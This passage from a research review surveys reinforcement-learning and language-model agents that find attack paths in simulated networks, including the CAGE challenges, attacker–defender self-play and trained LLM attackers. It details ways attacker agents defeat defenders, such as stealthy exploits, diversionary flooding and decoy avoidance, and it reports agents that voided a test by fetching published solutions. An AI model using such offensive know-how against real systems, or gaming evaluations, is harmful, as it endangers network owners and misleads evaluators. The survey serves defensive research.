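All the networks contain the same four planted weaknesses. Two reveal stored passwords for neighbouring machines, and two reveal only that the neighbours exist. The test networks therefore had new layouts but could be attacked with familiar moves. Their passwords were also widely exposed. The chance that a machine had stored a neighbour's password for a given service ranged from 40 to 80 percent, depending on the network. A company that patches its machines and limits its connections would have a network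 more like the ones the team left out, and finding an overlooked route there would be more valuable.

Of six learning methods, PPO performed best. The team compared them on a scale that ran from the performance of a random agent to the capture of every reachable machine. More than a quarter of the runs with A2C fell below the random agent. The final test of PPO used 20 training runs and 100 episodes for each, on networks of intermediate connectivity:

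| Steps allowed | Attack paths found | Reachable machines captured | Minimum actions needed, as a share of actions taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 61.3% | 58.8% | 28.4% |
| 1,000 | 74.0% | 64.5% | 21.4% |
| 1,500 | 79.9% | 68.7% | 18.1% |

The last column shows how inefficiently the agent worked. If an episode ran for all 1,500 steps, about 270 well-chosen actions could have captured the same machines. Even with the largest allowance, the agent missed nearly a third of the machines it could have reached.

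In this table, an attack path is a single link between two machines rather than a complete route from a foothold to a target, and the 80 percent refers to these links. Terranova and colleagues draw an arrow from one machine to another whenever a weakness on the first reveals a valid credential for the second. They call the resulting map the access graph and count each arrow as an attack path.

The difference is huge in a well-connected network. If ten machines all store each other's passwords, the access graph has 90 arrows. The number of routes from one particular machine to another, without visiting any machine twice, is

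$$\sum_{k=0}^{8} \frac{8!}{(8-k)!} = 109{,}601.$$

An agent can find most of the arrows while trying only a tiny fraction of the routes, so finding 80 percent of the arrows doesn't mean it explored 80 percent of the ways to attack a network. Counting arrows is still useful to a defender, because removing one stored password can close many routes.

A random agent is also easy to beat. A harder baseline would be a fixed script that repeatedly searches each captured machine for passwords and tries them on every discovered machine. With four weaknesses and 11 actions, such a script might do very well, and beating it would show that the agent had learned something less obvious. The study does not include this comparison.

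The team proposes that an analyst scan a company's network for services, weaknesses and firewall rules, build a graph from the results, and run the agent on it many times. The analyst would then look for the weaknesses and machines that the agent uses most, which could help in deciding what to repair first. However, a planning algorithm could search the same graph completely. Terranova and colleagues also acknowledge that their agent is limited to the weaknesses on its list and needs retraining when new ones appear.

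### Describing machines and weaknesses as vectors

In its next study, the team tried to remove that restriction. *Scalable and Generalizable RL Agents for Attack Path Discovery* (2025) replaces fixed lists of machines and weaknesses with vectors, lists of numbers that place similar things close together. A policy that works with vectors can choose a weakness that was absent from its training networks if the weakness's description resembles those of weaknesses used in training.

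According to C-CyberBattleSim's *Data Scraping*, the team first used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, to find 50 services with many known weaknesses and estimate how common each one is. It then looked up 172 versions of these services in the US National Vulnerability Database and found 829 vulnerabilities, each with a short written description. A generator places the services on simulated machines, using the more common ones more often.

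A language model then turns each description into a vector, so flaws described in similar words get similar vectors. Separately, the classifier mentioned earlier uses the description to predict which of 11 attacker goals the flaw serves. C-CyberBattleSim treats these goals as the flaw's possible effects and doesn't simulate the effects in any more detail.

Each machine is also represented by a vector. A machine's record contains its privilege level, firewall rules and status, and combined vectors for its services and known weaknesses. C-CyberBattleSim's *Embedding Model* describes a graph neural network that compresses this record and the machine's connections into a vector of fixed length. During training, a second network tries to rebuild the original records and connections from the vectors, so the vectors have to keep useful information. The team discards the second network after training.

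The agent receives one vector for the part of the network it has discovered. One way to calculate it is to average the vectors of the discovered machines:

$$\mathbf{h}_G = \frac{1}{|V|} \sum_{v \in V} \mathbf{h}_v$$

Here $V$ is the set of discovered machines and $\mathbf{h}_v$ is the vector of machine $v$. The length of the result doesn't depend on the number of machines.

The policy outputs another vector, which describes a source machine, a target machine, a weakness and an effect. This vector usually doesn't match any real option exactly, so the program carries out the closest valid action in the current network. When a new weakness appears in a network, its vector is added to the set of options, and the policy can choose it without retraining.

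Terranova and colleagues tested the method in 800 simulated scenarios. By their measure, the new agents scaled 9.3 times better on average than agents with fixed lists. Agents that trained in simpler scenarios achieved an average generalisation score of 89 percent in more complex ones. On scans of real and emulated networks, they achieved 75 percent of the score they would have had if trained directly on those scans.

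This is an advance on the 2024 agent, which covered only four weaknesses. But a weakness that is new to the policy is already listed in a public database, so exploiting it isn't a new technique.

### Where errors enter

Mistakes in the predicted effects can create false attack paths and hide real ones. On test examples, the classifier reached an F1 score of 0.76. This score combines precision, $P$, the share of predicted effects that are correct, and recall, $R$, the share of true effects that the classifier finds:

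$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If precision and recall are equal, about a quarter of the predicted effects are wrong and about a quarter of the true ones are missing. If a path uses four different weaknesses, and each predicted effect has an independent 76 percent chance of being correct, all four will be correct only $0.76^4$, or about 33 percent, of the time. The true figure for a given path could be much higher or lower, since some effects are easier to predict than others and an agent may favour weaknesses whose predicted effects are overstated.

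Wrongly labeling a weakness as "execution" matters more than some other classifier mistakes, because in C-CyberBattleSim that effect lets the agent achieve any of the others. The simulation can then treat a minor flaw as a way to take over the machine, steal its data or shut it down.

A correct label may also lead to the wrong result. A simplified sample entry in the documentation describes a flaw that lets a malicious server get around restrictions in a program for copying files. The entry gives a 98 percent probability for the label "credential access", and the simulator treats credential access much like lateral movement. In reality, someone would first have to connect to the malicious server. The simulator's broad effects leave out that condition, so an agent could report a path that requires such a connection without ever having had to bring one about.

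Vectors also lose information. Averaging the vectors of 100 machines gives each machine a weight of only 1%, so the agent may overlook the one server that makes an attack possible. Flaws described in similar words can also have similar vectors despite an important difference, such as whether they require a password. The agent can't exploit this confusion, because the simulator checks the required privileges before it allows an attack, but the agent may waste moves or miss a usable weakness.

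The data also describe the wrong part of a company. Shodan finds devices visible from the internet, and the list of services includes cameras and home routers. Lateral movement happens mostly behind a company's firewall, where the mix of machines may be quite different.

The 89 percent score doesn't show whether the labels are correct, because the rules for training and testing both come from the same predicted effects. An agent that learns to exploit a false label will be rewarded for it again in the test. The result on scans has a similar weakness. A scan lists what a network contains, but a simulator must supply the effects of each move before an agent can practise on it. The 75 percent figure compares two agents' scores under such rules, so it isn't the share of attacks that would succeed on the scanned machines.

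### What coverage can measure

Coverage, the measure behind the 80 percent result, is the number of paths an agent finds divided by the number that exist. Calculating it requires the complete access graph of every test network, which Terranova and colleagues could build because they had generated the networks and planted the weaknesses themselves. Coverage is therefore a good test of whether an agent can search a network it doesn't know, but researchers can use it only on networks where they already know every path.

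On a company's real network, nobody knows how many attack paths exist, so nobody can calculate the agent's coverage. In a simulation, the figure can be misleading if the model is incomplete. Suppose the real database in the four-machine network also accepts the file server's password, but the designer left this out of the model. An agent that finds every path in the model has 100 percent coverage even though it missed the easiest way into the database, because the total doesn't include that path.

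A better test of discovery would start with a copy of a real network and a list of the routes that its owner and a complete planner have already found. The agent would propose routes, and testers would try any that weren't on the list. They could then count the confirmed discoveries without knowing how many routes there were to find. To be useful, the agent would have to find new routes on networks that a planner cannot search completely.

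*ShotFlex* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) uses prior knowledge to prune the search and reports much more efficient penetration testing. Pruning makes sense when a tester wants a working route quickly, but in a search for overlooked routes it risks removing options that experts consider unlikely. Faster path generation therefore doesn't show that an agent can find new attack paths.

Work published in 2026 has mostly improved the tools. *Continuous CyberBattleSim*, a presentation by the Lorraine team, describes the simulator's data, predicted effects and vectors, but reports no new attack. *NASimJax*, which cites both of the team's studies, uses graphics processors to speed up training. *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* tests how well attacking agents perform when a network's addresses change.

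Nobody appears to have confirmed any path from these studies by carrying it out on a working company network. The 2025 study came closest, because some of its scans described real systems. The 12 chains that APEX, the planner for single machines, found on practice machines were checked by hand, but the learning agents' paths have not yet passed even that check.

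## Training attackers and defenders against each other

The red agents in the attack-path studies trained on networks whose defences did not adapt to them. Real defenders react, and learning has its clearest advantage over planning when the opponent reacts. Some researchers therefore train attackers and defenders together, hoping that each will force the other to find something new. Most researchers still train one side against a scripted opponent, and tests show how much the resulting agents depend on that script.

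### CAGE Challenge 2 and its scripted attackers

The second CAGE challenge, held in 2022, has become a standard test for defending agents. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes its network of 13 machines in three subnets. The first subnet holds five user machines. The second holds three enterprise servers and the defender's machine. The third holds three more machines and the operational server, which keeps a factory running.

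The red agent starts with administrator rights on one user machine and must move from there to the operational server and disrupt it. The blue agent has 145 possible actions. It can analyse a machine, set up a decoy service, remove an intruder who has only ordinary user rights, or restore the machine to a clean state. Restoring removes any intruder but interrupts the machine's users.

At each step, the blue agent's reward is

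$$R = -0.1\,(h-1) - s - c - 10\,d,$$

where $h$ and $s$ are the numbers of ordinary machines and servers on which the attacker has administrator rights. The value of $c$ is 1 if the defender restored a machine in that step, and $d$ is 1 if the attacker disrupted the operational server. The best possible score is zero. If the attacker disrupted the server throughout a 100-step episode, the defender would lose about 1,000 points.

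Three scripted attackers test the defenders. B-line starts with the network's layout and takes the shortest route to the operational server. Meander starts without the layout and tries to gain administrator rights on every machine in one subnet before moving to the next. Sleep does nothing, which tests whether a defender leaves a healthy network alone. Against B-line, the winning defender lost only about 14 points in 100 steps.

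### Learning one opponent's habits

An agent gets practice only in the situations that its opponent creates. B-line never wanders through the user machines, so a defender that trains against it has little reason to learn how to protect them. Foley, Hicks and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect in the first CAGE challenge, which used the same two active attackers. They trained one defender against each attacker, then tested both defenders against both attackers:

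| Defender | Score against B-line | Score against Meander |
|---|---|---|
| Trained against B-line | −10.80 | −61.05 |
| Trained against Meander | −38.52 | −7.06 |
| Controller that chooses between the two | −11.01 | −5.84 |

Each specialist lost more than five times as many points to the attacker it had not trained against as to the one it had. The controller, which won the challenge, learned which specialist to use at each step and did well against both attackers, but it has no specialist for a third kind of attacker.

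Kiely and colleagues found a similar pattern in the second challenge. The runner-up relied heavily on one type of decoy against B-line, which keeps attempting the same plan, and on a wide range of decoys against Meander. Kiely and colleagues also write that a single policy trained against one attacker does poorly against others, while one trained against all of them does worse against each than a specialist would.

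An attacker can learn habits in the same way. For example, a red agent that has learned to arrive just after a defender's regular checks would lose its advantage against a defender that checks at random intervals.

### Defenders against an attacker they had not met

In *Beyond CAGE*, Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022) at Apple tested six of their own entries to the second challenge, including the runner-up, against an unfamiliar attacker. They created it by making one small change to Meander, which normally never attacks a machine it has already exploited, even after the defender has removed it from that machine. The new version, RandomMeander, can attack any machine it knows about, including those it already controls.

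That wastes moves, so RandomMeander is less efficient. Against a defender that did nothing, it caused 794 points of damage in 100 steps, compared with 972 for Meander. Yet five of the six learning defenders did 11 to 65 percent worse against RandomMeander than against Meander. The runner-up's score fell from −19.45 to −26.83. The sixth defender, which had been the weakest against Meander, improved.

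The likely reason is that RandomMeander tries to retake machines it has lost, and none of the defenders had faced an attacker that does this. The damage was still small compared with the −175 scored by a simple rule that only restored machines. Wolk and colleagues suggest that some untested strategy might do much better than RandomMeander. A learning attacker is well suited to finding such a strategy.

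The team also altered the network. Swapping two enterprise servers, along with their operating systems, lowered the runner-up's total across all test lengths from −57 to −172. Each part of the defender's observation refers to a particular machine, and a decoy works only on certain operating systems, so the defender was setting up the wrong decoys. Adding connections between the user machines and the enterprise servers lowered the total only to −71. The team considers unexpected connections more likely in practice than swapped servers, because defenders usually know what their machines run but may not know every route between them.

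### How the scripted attackers behave

A good score against B-line or Meander means less if those attackers play badly. In *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025) at SRI, a research institute, examined whether they do. The team ran the first- and third-placed defenders of the second challenge for 9,000 episodes each and recorded the state of every exposed machine before and after each move.

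The attackers wasted many of their moves. About 40 percent of their service scans targeted machines they had already scanned, and 40 to 45 percent of their attempts to gain administrator rights targeted machines where they already had them. They also tended to repeat failed attacks against the same service. Many episodes settled into a loop in which the attacker exploited a machine and the defender immediately restored it.

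The defenders wasted moves too. Removal made up about 56 percent of the winning defender's actions, but fewer than one removal in 200 hit a machine where the intruder had the ordinary access that removal can undo. Claypoole and colleagues found that some important actions on both sides were between 40 and 99 percent ineffective. The winner could make so many useless removals because they carried no penalty and its opponents gave it time.

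Decoys blocked up to 94 percent of the exploits that would have given the attacker privileged access immediately, but this often led to more successful exploits that gave ordinary access. This figure comes from attackers that don't learn from failure. An attacker that recognised decoys could make them much less useful. The fourth CAGE challenge gives red agents an action for detecting decoys, and a language model trained as an attacker in *Trident* (2026) learned to avoid them.

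Researchers still use these scripts. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026) describes defenders trained in the second challenge's network against red agents with fixed strategies.

### How self-play works

In self-play, attackers and defenders train against each other so that both keep changing. The simplest version alternates between them:

1. Hold the blue policy fixed and train the red agent until it stops improving.
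2. Hold the new red policy fixed and train the blue agent against it.
3. Go back to the first step.

In simultaneous self-play, both agents update after every batch of episodes, so neither has to wait for the other. But because each agent's opponent keeps changing, a move that worked in one batch may fail in the next.

Many designs make the game zero-sum, so that every point the attacker gains is a point the defender loses. If $G$ is the attacker's discounted return, the attacker looks for a policy $\pi_R$ that achieves

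$$\max_{\pi_R}\,\min_{\pi_B}\,\mathbb{E}\left[G(\pi_R,\pi_B)\right],$$

the highest average return it can secure when the defender answers with its best policy $\pi_B$.

Alternating training can go on for ever without getting closer to that goal. In the four-machine network from earlier sections, the web-server route was worth 88.4 to the attacker and the credential route 78.5. Suppose the defender can guard only one server per episode, and an attacker who heads for the guarded server earns nothing:

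| Attacker's route | Defender guards the web server | Defender guards the file server |
|---|---|---|
| Web server | 0 | 88.4 |
| Credential | 78.5 | 0 |

If the defender guards the file server, the attacker learns to take the web server. The defender then learns to guard the web server, so the attacker goes back to stealing the credential on the file server, and the defender returns to guarding that. After a hundred rounds, the defender is as easy to beat as it was at the start, even though each new policy beats the one before it and the training curves show constant improvement.

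A pool of past opponents prevents this. If each side has to train against old policies as well as the latest one, the defender can't forget the file server while it learns to protect the web server. The best solution is then a mixture. If the defender guards the web server with probability $p$, both routes are worth the same to the attacker when

$$88.4\,(1-p) = 78.5\,p,$$

which gives $p \approx 0.53$ and holds the attacker to about 41.6 points on average. The attacker's best mixture takes the web-server route in about 47 percent of episodes. It uses the more valuable route slightly less often because the defender guards that route more.

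The mixture is useful for finding attacks because the red agent has to keep both routes, whereas an agent trained against a fixed defence normally settles on one.

Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, describe a systematic way to build such pools, called policy-space response oracles. It starts with a few attackers and defenders and repeats three steps:

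1. Run every attacker against every defender to fill in a table of average scores.
2. Calculate the mixture of policies for each side from which neither can gain by switching to another policy in the pool. This is a Nash equilibrium.
3. Train a new attacker against the defenders' mixture and a new defender against the attackers' mixture, and add both to the pool.

The process stops when neither new policy improves on the existing mixture. Researchers judge the result by its exploitability, the most that either side could gain by changing its policy while the other side keeps its own. In the example, if the defender always guards the file server and the attacker always takes the web server, the defender could save 88.4 points by switching. The mixtures have an exploitability of zero.

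Filling in the table takes the most computation. With 20 attackers and 20 defenders, there are 400 pairs, so running 1,000 episodes per pair takes 400,000 episodes. *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents* (Palmer, Swaby and colleagues, 2025) uses the closely related double oracle algorithm, which also requires a lot of computation. Lanier and colleagues reduce the computation by simulating only the pairs most likely to affect the equilibrium and predicting the other scores with a learned model.

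Training against a pool of opponents doesn't always work. According to Wolk and colleagues, Hammar and Stadler combined opponent pools with self-play in 2020 and still struggled to reach a stable policy against a changing attacker. Low exploitability can also be misleading, because in practice researchers estimate it by training a new attacker and measuring how much it gains. If that attacker misses a long or unusual route, the defence looks secure even though the route is open.

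Real security contests are rarely zero-sum. Lanier and colleagues allow the two sides to value the same outcome differently. In the second CAGE challenge, for example, the defender loses a point for restoring a machine, but the attacker doesn't necessarily gain from this. A defender's equilibrium strategy in a zero-sum game limits its losses against any attacker, but without the zero-sum assumption, this guarantee no longer covers an attacker with different aims, such as one who would rather destroy data than steal it.

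### MARLon: adding a learning defender to CyberBattleSim

Kunz and colleagues added a trainable defender to CyberBattleSim and called the result MARLon. The defender can reinstall a machine, block or allow a type of traffic, and stop or start a service. It sees every firewall rule, the status of every service and which machines the attacker has taken, which is far more than a real defender would know.

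The two agents take turns. The blue agent's reward is the red agent's last reward with the sign reversed, so the game is almost zero-sum. The exception is that the blue agent loses 5,000 points if it lets the network's availability drop below 60 percent. This penalty stops it from defending the network by switching everything off. The team trained both agents with PPO on the ten-node ToyCTF network for 300,000 steps, in episodes of up to 2,000 steps.

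The first attempt at joint training failed. The red agent scored only 6 points against the blue agent and scored the same with no defender, so its low score was not evidence of a strong defence. An attacker that chose valid moves at random had scored 61, even in episodes that ended after about 140 steps.

The cause was a rule that ended the episode whenever the blue agent broke the availability limit. Early in training the blue agent did this constantly, so the red agent kept restarting and never practised the later stages of an attack. By the time the blue agent had learned to respect the limit, it was too far ahead. The team kept the penalty for breaking the limit but let the episode continue. After that change, the red agent scored 96 against its training partner.

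Joint training appeared to help the defender. An attacker trained separately, with a different algorithm, scored 321 on an undefended network, 127 ± 52 against a defender trained on random attacks, and 99 ± 23 against the jointly trained defender. The last two ranges are 95 percent intervals and overlap considerably, so it is uncertain whether joint training works better than training on random attacks, but it is much clearer that either trained defender is better than none.

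Kunz and colleagues conclude that the benefits of joint training are much less obvious for the attacker than for the defender. Their paper gives two very different scores for the jointly trained attacker on an undefended network, 310 in one table and 118 in another. The first is close to the 320 scored by an attacker trained without an opponent, and the second is much worse. Against the jointly trained defender, the attacker trained without an opponent scored 138 and the jointly trained one scored 96.

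Later experiments with MARLon also showed signs of overspecialisation. A defender trained against a PPO attacker did well against that attacker but poorly against one trained with A2C. Two agents that train only with each other can adapt too closely to each other's behaviour, just as a defender can to a scripted attacker. MARLon had no pool of past opponents to prevent this. Its published results are scores rather than descriptions of new attacks.

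*Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics* examines whether joint training weakens either side. The fourth CAGE challenge trains only defenders, and the paper extends it so that both red and blue teams evolve. It compares this with a baseline of training only one side.

### Attackers trained to beat strong defenders

A DARPA-funded team at Vanderbilt University provides stronger evidence about learned attackers. In *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026), Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos trained red agents against two of the best defenders for the second CAGE challenge. One was the 2022 winner, from Cardiff University. The other, KEEP, is a 2026 design that uses a graph neural network to handle different network layouts.

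In some experiments the team gave the attacker two more actions. One floods a machine with traffic, which can distract the defender. The other is a stealthy exploit that the defender's monitoring detects 10 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for the ordinary exploit. If an attack needs two exploits and detections are independent, using the stealthy one raises the chance that both go unnoticed from 0.25 percent to 81 percent.

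The team also replaced the challenge's reward with a staged one, based on a behaviour tree, a structure that breaks a task into ordered steps and tracks progress through them. When flooding is available, the first stage rewards the attacker for flooding at least three machines. Later stages reward it for moving from the user machines to the enterprise servers, reaching the operational server and disrupting it repeatedly. The red agent in the staged columns below also receives its current stage as an input. The figures show the share of steps in which each attacker disrupted the operational server:

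| Red agent's action list | Cardiff, original reward | Cardiff, staged reward | KEEP, original reward | KEEP, staged reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| With flooding | 4% | 61% | 0% | 43% |
| With stealthy exploits | 7% | 72% | 14% | 71% |
| With both | 24% | 67% | 15% | 63% |

B-line and Meander never disrupted the server against either defender. The highest disruption rate, 73 percent, came from attacker versions that used the staged reward but did not receive the stage as an input.

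In the first row, a learned attacker with no new actions disrupted the server in about two-thirds of steps against the Cardiff defender, the 2022 winner. Tests against the scripted attackers had not exposed this weakness. The Cardiff defender has separate policies trained for B-line and Meander and uses a fixed rule to choose between them, so an attacker that resembles neither may leave it with no suitable policy. The team's attackers found no such weakness in KEEP.

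The other rows are weaker evidence of discovery. Potteiger and colleagues wrote the new actions, set their detection rates and designed the reward to make the agent flood machines first. The agent learned how to carry out the plan against a particular defender, but the idea of a diversion came from people. They report how often the attacks worked, but not which sequences of moves the attackers used. For each setting, they picked the best of four trained attackers, which is reasonable when looking for weaknesses but overstates what a typical training run would find.

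The team then retrained KEEP against the learned attackers, mixing in B-line and Meander to preserve its performance against them. When the attacker had both new actions, KEEP's score improved from −894 to −40 and the disruptions stopped. Its score against B-line worsened slightly, from −15 to −21. The team did not train a new attacker against the retrained KEEP, so the retraining may have removed the weakness or only replaced it with another.

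Potteiger and colleagues report that Makarem, Razaz and Saleh, in another 2026 study, trained attackers and defenders together on attack graphs, using Q-learning and DQN with a fixed set of attacker actions. Joint training on such a graph can show which attack routes still work against a defence, but it can't find routes that aren't already in the graph.

A wide range of scripted attackers may be enough for a company that only wants a robust defender. In *Training RL Agents for Multi-Objective Network Defense Tasks*, Molina-Markham, Robaina and colleagues (2025) varied the network's size, the users' behaviour and the attacker's goals during training, and raised the difficulty as the defender improved. This defender practised against data theft and ransomware but never against a denial-of-service attack from a single machine. On a network of 200 machines, it still handled that attack better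 than a defender trained only on that attack, although the specialist provided better service to users when there was no attack. Because people wrote all the attackers, this method can prepare a defender for variations but doesn't search for attacks that nobody has thought of.

### Whether joint training can reveal attacks early

At best, joint training will find attacks before real intruders use them, giving companies time to prepare. The specialists at the 2025 workshop recommended moving beyond fixed attackers because training against them produces brittle defenders. They were more cautious about early discovery. Hicks and colleagues write only that co-evolution may "in principle" produce new strategies that lead to pre-emptive protection for real networks.

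There is good reason to expect some discoveries from this method, because each time the defender blocks a route, the attacker gets less reward from it and has to look for another. A long contest can therefore cover routes that a single training run would leave unexplored. The attacker can also learn to time its actions according to how the defender responds. The attack on the Cardiff defender shows that a learned opponent can expose weaknesses that scripted ones miss.

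But that weakness was in a defending policy, so a company that doesn't use the policy has nothing to fix. Joint training has the same problem more broadly, because the red agent is rewarded for beating its blue opponent, whether through a gap in the firewall rules or a quirk of the opponent's neural network. Researchers could tell the two apart by replaying each successful attack against several unrelated defenders, and with no defender at all. An attack that works only against the defender it was trained with probably exploits a quirk, while one that works in every test is more likely to reveal a problem with the network, provided the simulator is accurate.

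None of the experiments by Kunz, Potteiger or their colleagues was designed to test whether red agents can find attacks before real attackers use them. To test this, researchers could build a simulator using only what specialists knew by a certain date, train both sides, and publish the attacks the red agents found. They could then check later reports of real intrusions to see whether any of those attacks had come into use, and compare the published attacks with those found by a planner given the same information to see whether the training had been necessary.

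## Language models as attacking agents

The red agents described so far started with no knowledge of security and learned in a simulator. Researchers now also use language models as attackers. A language model is a neural network trained to continue text, and the enormous amount of text it is trained on includes a great deal about breaking into computers. *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration* cites an early comparison in NetSecGame, where ready-made language models mostly matched or outperformed agents that had trained there for thousands of episodes.

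### What the attacker already knows

A language-model agent works in a loop. A program sends the model the goal and a record of events so far, the model replies with its next move, and the program carries out the move and adds the result to the record. The loop doesn't change the model's weights, so information gathered about a network is available to the agent only while it stays in the record.

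An agent built on a language model can read text, so it doesn't need each machine described by a fixed row of numbers. It can use an error message or a configuration file that its designers didn't anticipate. Ondřej and colleagues included language models in their test of networks with changed addresses. But a model can also misread its input. Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, found that a defending agent was sometimes wrong about which teammate had sent a warning.

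The larger difference is in the available moves. In an emulator, the agent can type any command, so the argument from the action list no longer applies. If a command consists of 20 pieces of text from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are

$$50{,}000^{20} \approx 10^{94}$$

possible commands, compared with 68 actions in the four-machine network. Nearly all of them are gibberish. An agent that started with random commands would probably never type a useful one, whereas a language model has read enough examples to begin with sensible ones. Inside a simulator, however, a language model can make only the moves that the simulator offers.

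This prior knowledge makes it harder to claim a discovery, because a method that the model recalls from its training text is already known, even if it surprises the researchers. Such a method can still reveal a new target or form part of a new attack chain, but it is not a new technique.

An agent trained from scratch also depends on human knowledge, through its list of actions, but a researcher can read that list and run a planner on it. Nobody can list everything in a language model's training data, so failing to find a method in the published literature is only weak evidence that the method didn't come from that data. Finding a flaw that the software's maker didn't know about is better evidence. The model can't have reproduced a description that nobody had written, although it may have found the flaw through its resemblance to others.

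GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is one of the strongest current models. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it can find previously unknown flaws and develop new ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, given the right tools and access. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an outside evaluation, reports that the model consistently finds and exploits serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

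An agent with internet access can also look up the answer. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) reports that a team of agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 captured 19 of 27 targets in a commercial practice network. The researchers could verify only 14 of the captures as genuine, and voided the run because the agents had fetched published solutions. A test of discovery needs a network whose solutions are secret as well as absent from the training text.

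### Pairing a language model with a learned policy

Language models are slow, which makes it hard to train them over many episodes. Castro and colleagues compared run times for defenders in the fourth CAGE challenge. A run took 45 seconds when KEEP, the learned defender, controlled all five blue agents. It took 4,705 seconds, or 104 times as long, when GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, was in control. At that ratio, an hour of simulation with KEEP would take more than four days with GPT-4o-mini.

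The language models also defended worse. Averaged over several scripted attackers, the all-language-model team scored −2,547 and the all-learned team −493. The comparison favours the learned team because it had trained on the challenge's reward, while the language models' prompt didn't mention a reward. The prompt also included a warning that restoring machines disrupts users, which may explain why the strongest model tested, o3-mini, avoided restoring them. Each test ran for only two episodes and the models date from early 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current models.

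*A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration* (Shaikh, Bastian and Shah) avoids the speed problem by splitting the attacker into a language model and a controller trained with PPO. The language model sets an intent every 20 steps, or sooner if an action fails. The intent specifies a kind of action, a target and how much risk to take. The controller then chooses one of ten actions at every step, using both the intent and its own observation of the network. The language model's weights stay frozen, so only the controller learns.

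The reward leads the controller through the stages of an intrusion. It earns 0.5 points for scanning a machine, 5 for capturing one, and 8 for its first capture in a defended subnet. It also gains 1 point for following the language model's intent and loses 0.3 for departing from it. The defender is H-MARL Expert, a team of five agents that investigate machines and restore any on which they find malicious files. The researchers ran each attacker for 200 episodes of up to 500 steps and counted the episodes in which it captured at least one machine by its own attack:

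| Attacker | Episodes with a capture | Attack attempts per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B with PPO | 100% | 17.8 |
| Foundation-Sec-8B with PPO | 94% | 11.6 |
| QwQ-32B alone | 30% | 1.3 |
| Foundation-Sec-8B alone | 6.5% | 108.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B alone | 1% | 5.5 |
| PPO alone | 0% | Almost none |

Qwen3-1.7B is a small general-purpose model, Foundation-Sec-8B specialises in security, and QwQ-32B in step-by-step reasoning. Attack attempts include exploits, privilege escalations and disruptions. Without a controller, QwQ-32B was the best of the language models but hardly attacked at all, whereas Foundation-Sec-8B attacked constantly and rarely captured anything. Adding the controller raised Qwen3-1.7B from two successful episodes to all 200.

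This is good evidence that the controller made these particular language models much more effective, but weaker evidence that PPO needs a language model. The controller trained without one repeated a single scanning action in nearly every step, and Shaikh and his co-authors acknowledge that they didn't tune its reward. In *Trident*, a different team trained a plain PPO attacker against the same defender, and the defender's score fell from −133 to −272, so PPO without a language model can be effective against this defender in a suitable setup.

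The success measure is also lenient, because an attacker that captures one unimportant machine in 500 steps counts as successful. The pair is limited in what it can discover because it can take only the controller's ten actions. The language model's wider knowledge can affect only the order and targets of those actions.

### Training the language model itself

*Trident* trains the language model rather than freezing it. The method gets around the slow speed by asking for one plan per episode instead of one move per step:

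1. A summary of earlier attacks goes to the planner, a language model with seven billion parameters.
2. The planner writes a complete strategy.
3. A second, frozen model turns the strategy into a program.
4. The program attacks a learned defender in the simulator, and the result gives the planner its reward.

For each summary, the planner writes eight strategies, and the algorithm compares their rewards with one another. If strategy $i$ earns $r_i$, its advantage is

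$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_8)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1,\ldots,r_8)}.$$

As in PPO, the advantage determines which strategies become more likely. The method compares each strategy with the other seven, so it does not need a second output to estimate the value of a situation.

Against KEEP, the trained planner's attacks lowered the defender's score from −202 to −2,084. The same model without training lowered it only to −499, and a plain PPO attacker lowered it to −311. The trained planner had no advantage over PPO in a second simulator, CyberWheel, where the defender's score fell from 4,575 to 36 against the planner and to −66 against PPO.

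*Trident* describes two of the resulting behaviours as novel. In CyberWheel, the attacker gives up on a machine after repeated failures, in case it is a decoy. In CAGE 4, it prioritises machines where it already has access. These behaviours are new only in comparison with the scripted attackers, since neither idea would be new to a security specialist and the planner's instructions already mention decoys.

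A person can also write a comparable attack. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, filled in the planner's format by hand, without a search or a language model. Their attacker moves faster towards administrator rights and keeps returning to machines it controls. It reduced H-MARL Expert's score to −843, close to the −850 that *Trident* reports. It reduced KEEP's score to −1,116, about half the damage the trained planner did, although these scores also include penalties for the defender's own repairs. The training therefore seems to have found good settings for a familiar kind of attacker, which is useful for testing defenders but isn't the discovery of an unknown attack.

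No published work appears to train a language model by reinforcement learning inside an emulated corporate network. Cost is one likely reason. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that a single long attack in its test network costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose weights anyone can download. Shaikh and his co-authors trained their controller for at least 20,000 episodes. At AISI's prices, that many attacks would cost $1.7 million with Claude and about $24,000 with DeepSeek.

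### Frontier models in emulated corporate networks

The leading models do well in simulated enterprise networks without having been trained in them. According to Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the company did not train the model specifically for cyber tasks, and its skill at them probably comes from general improvement.

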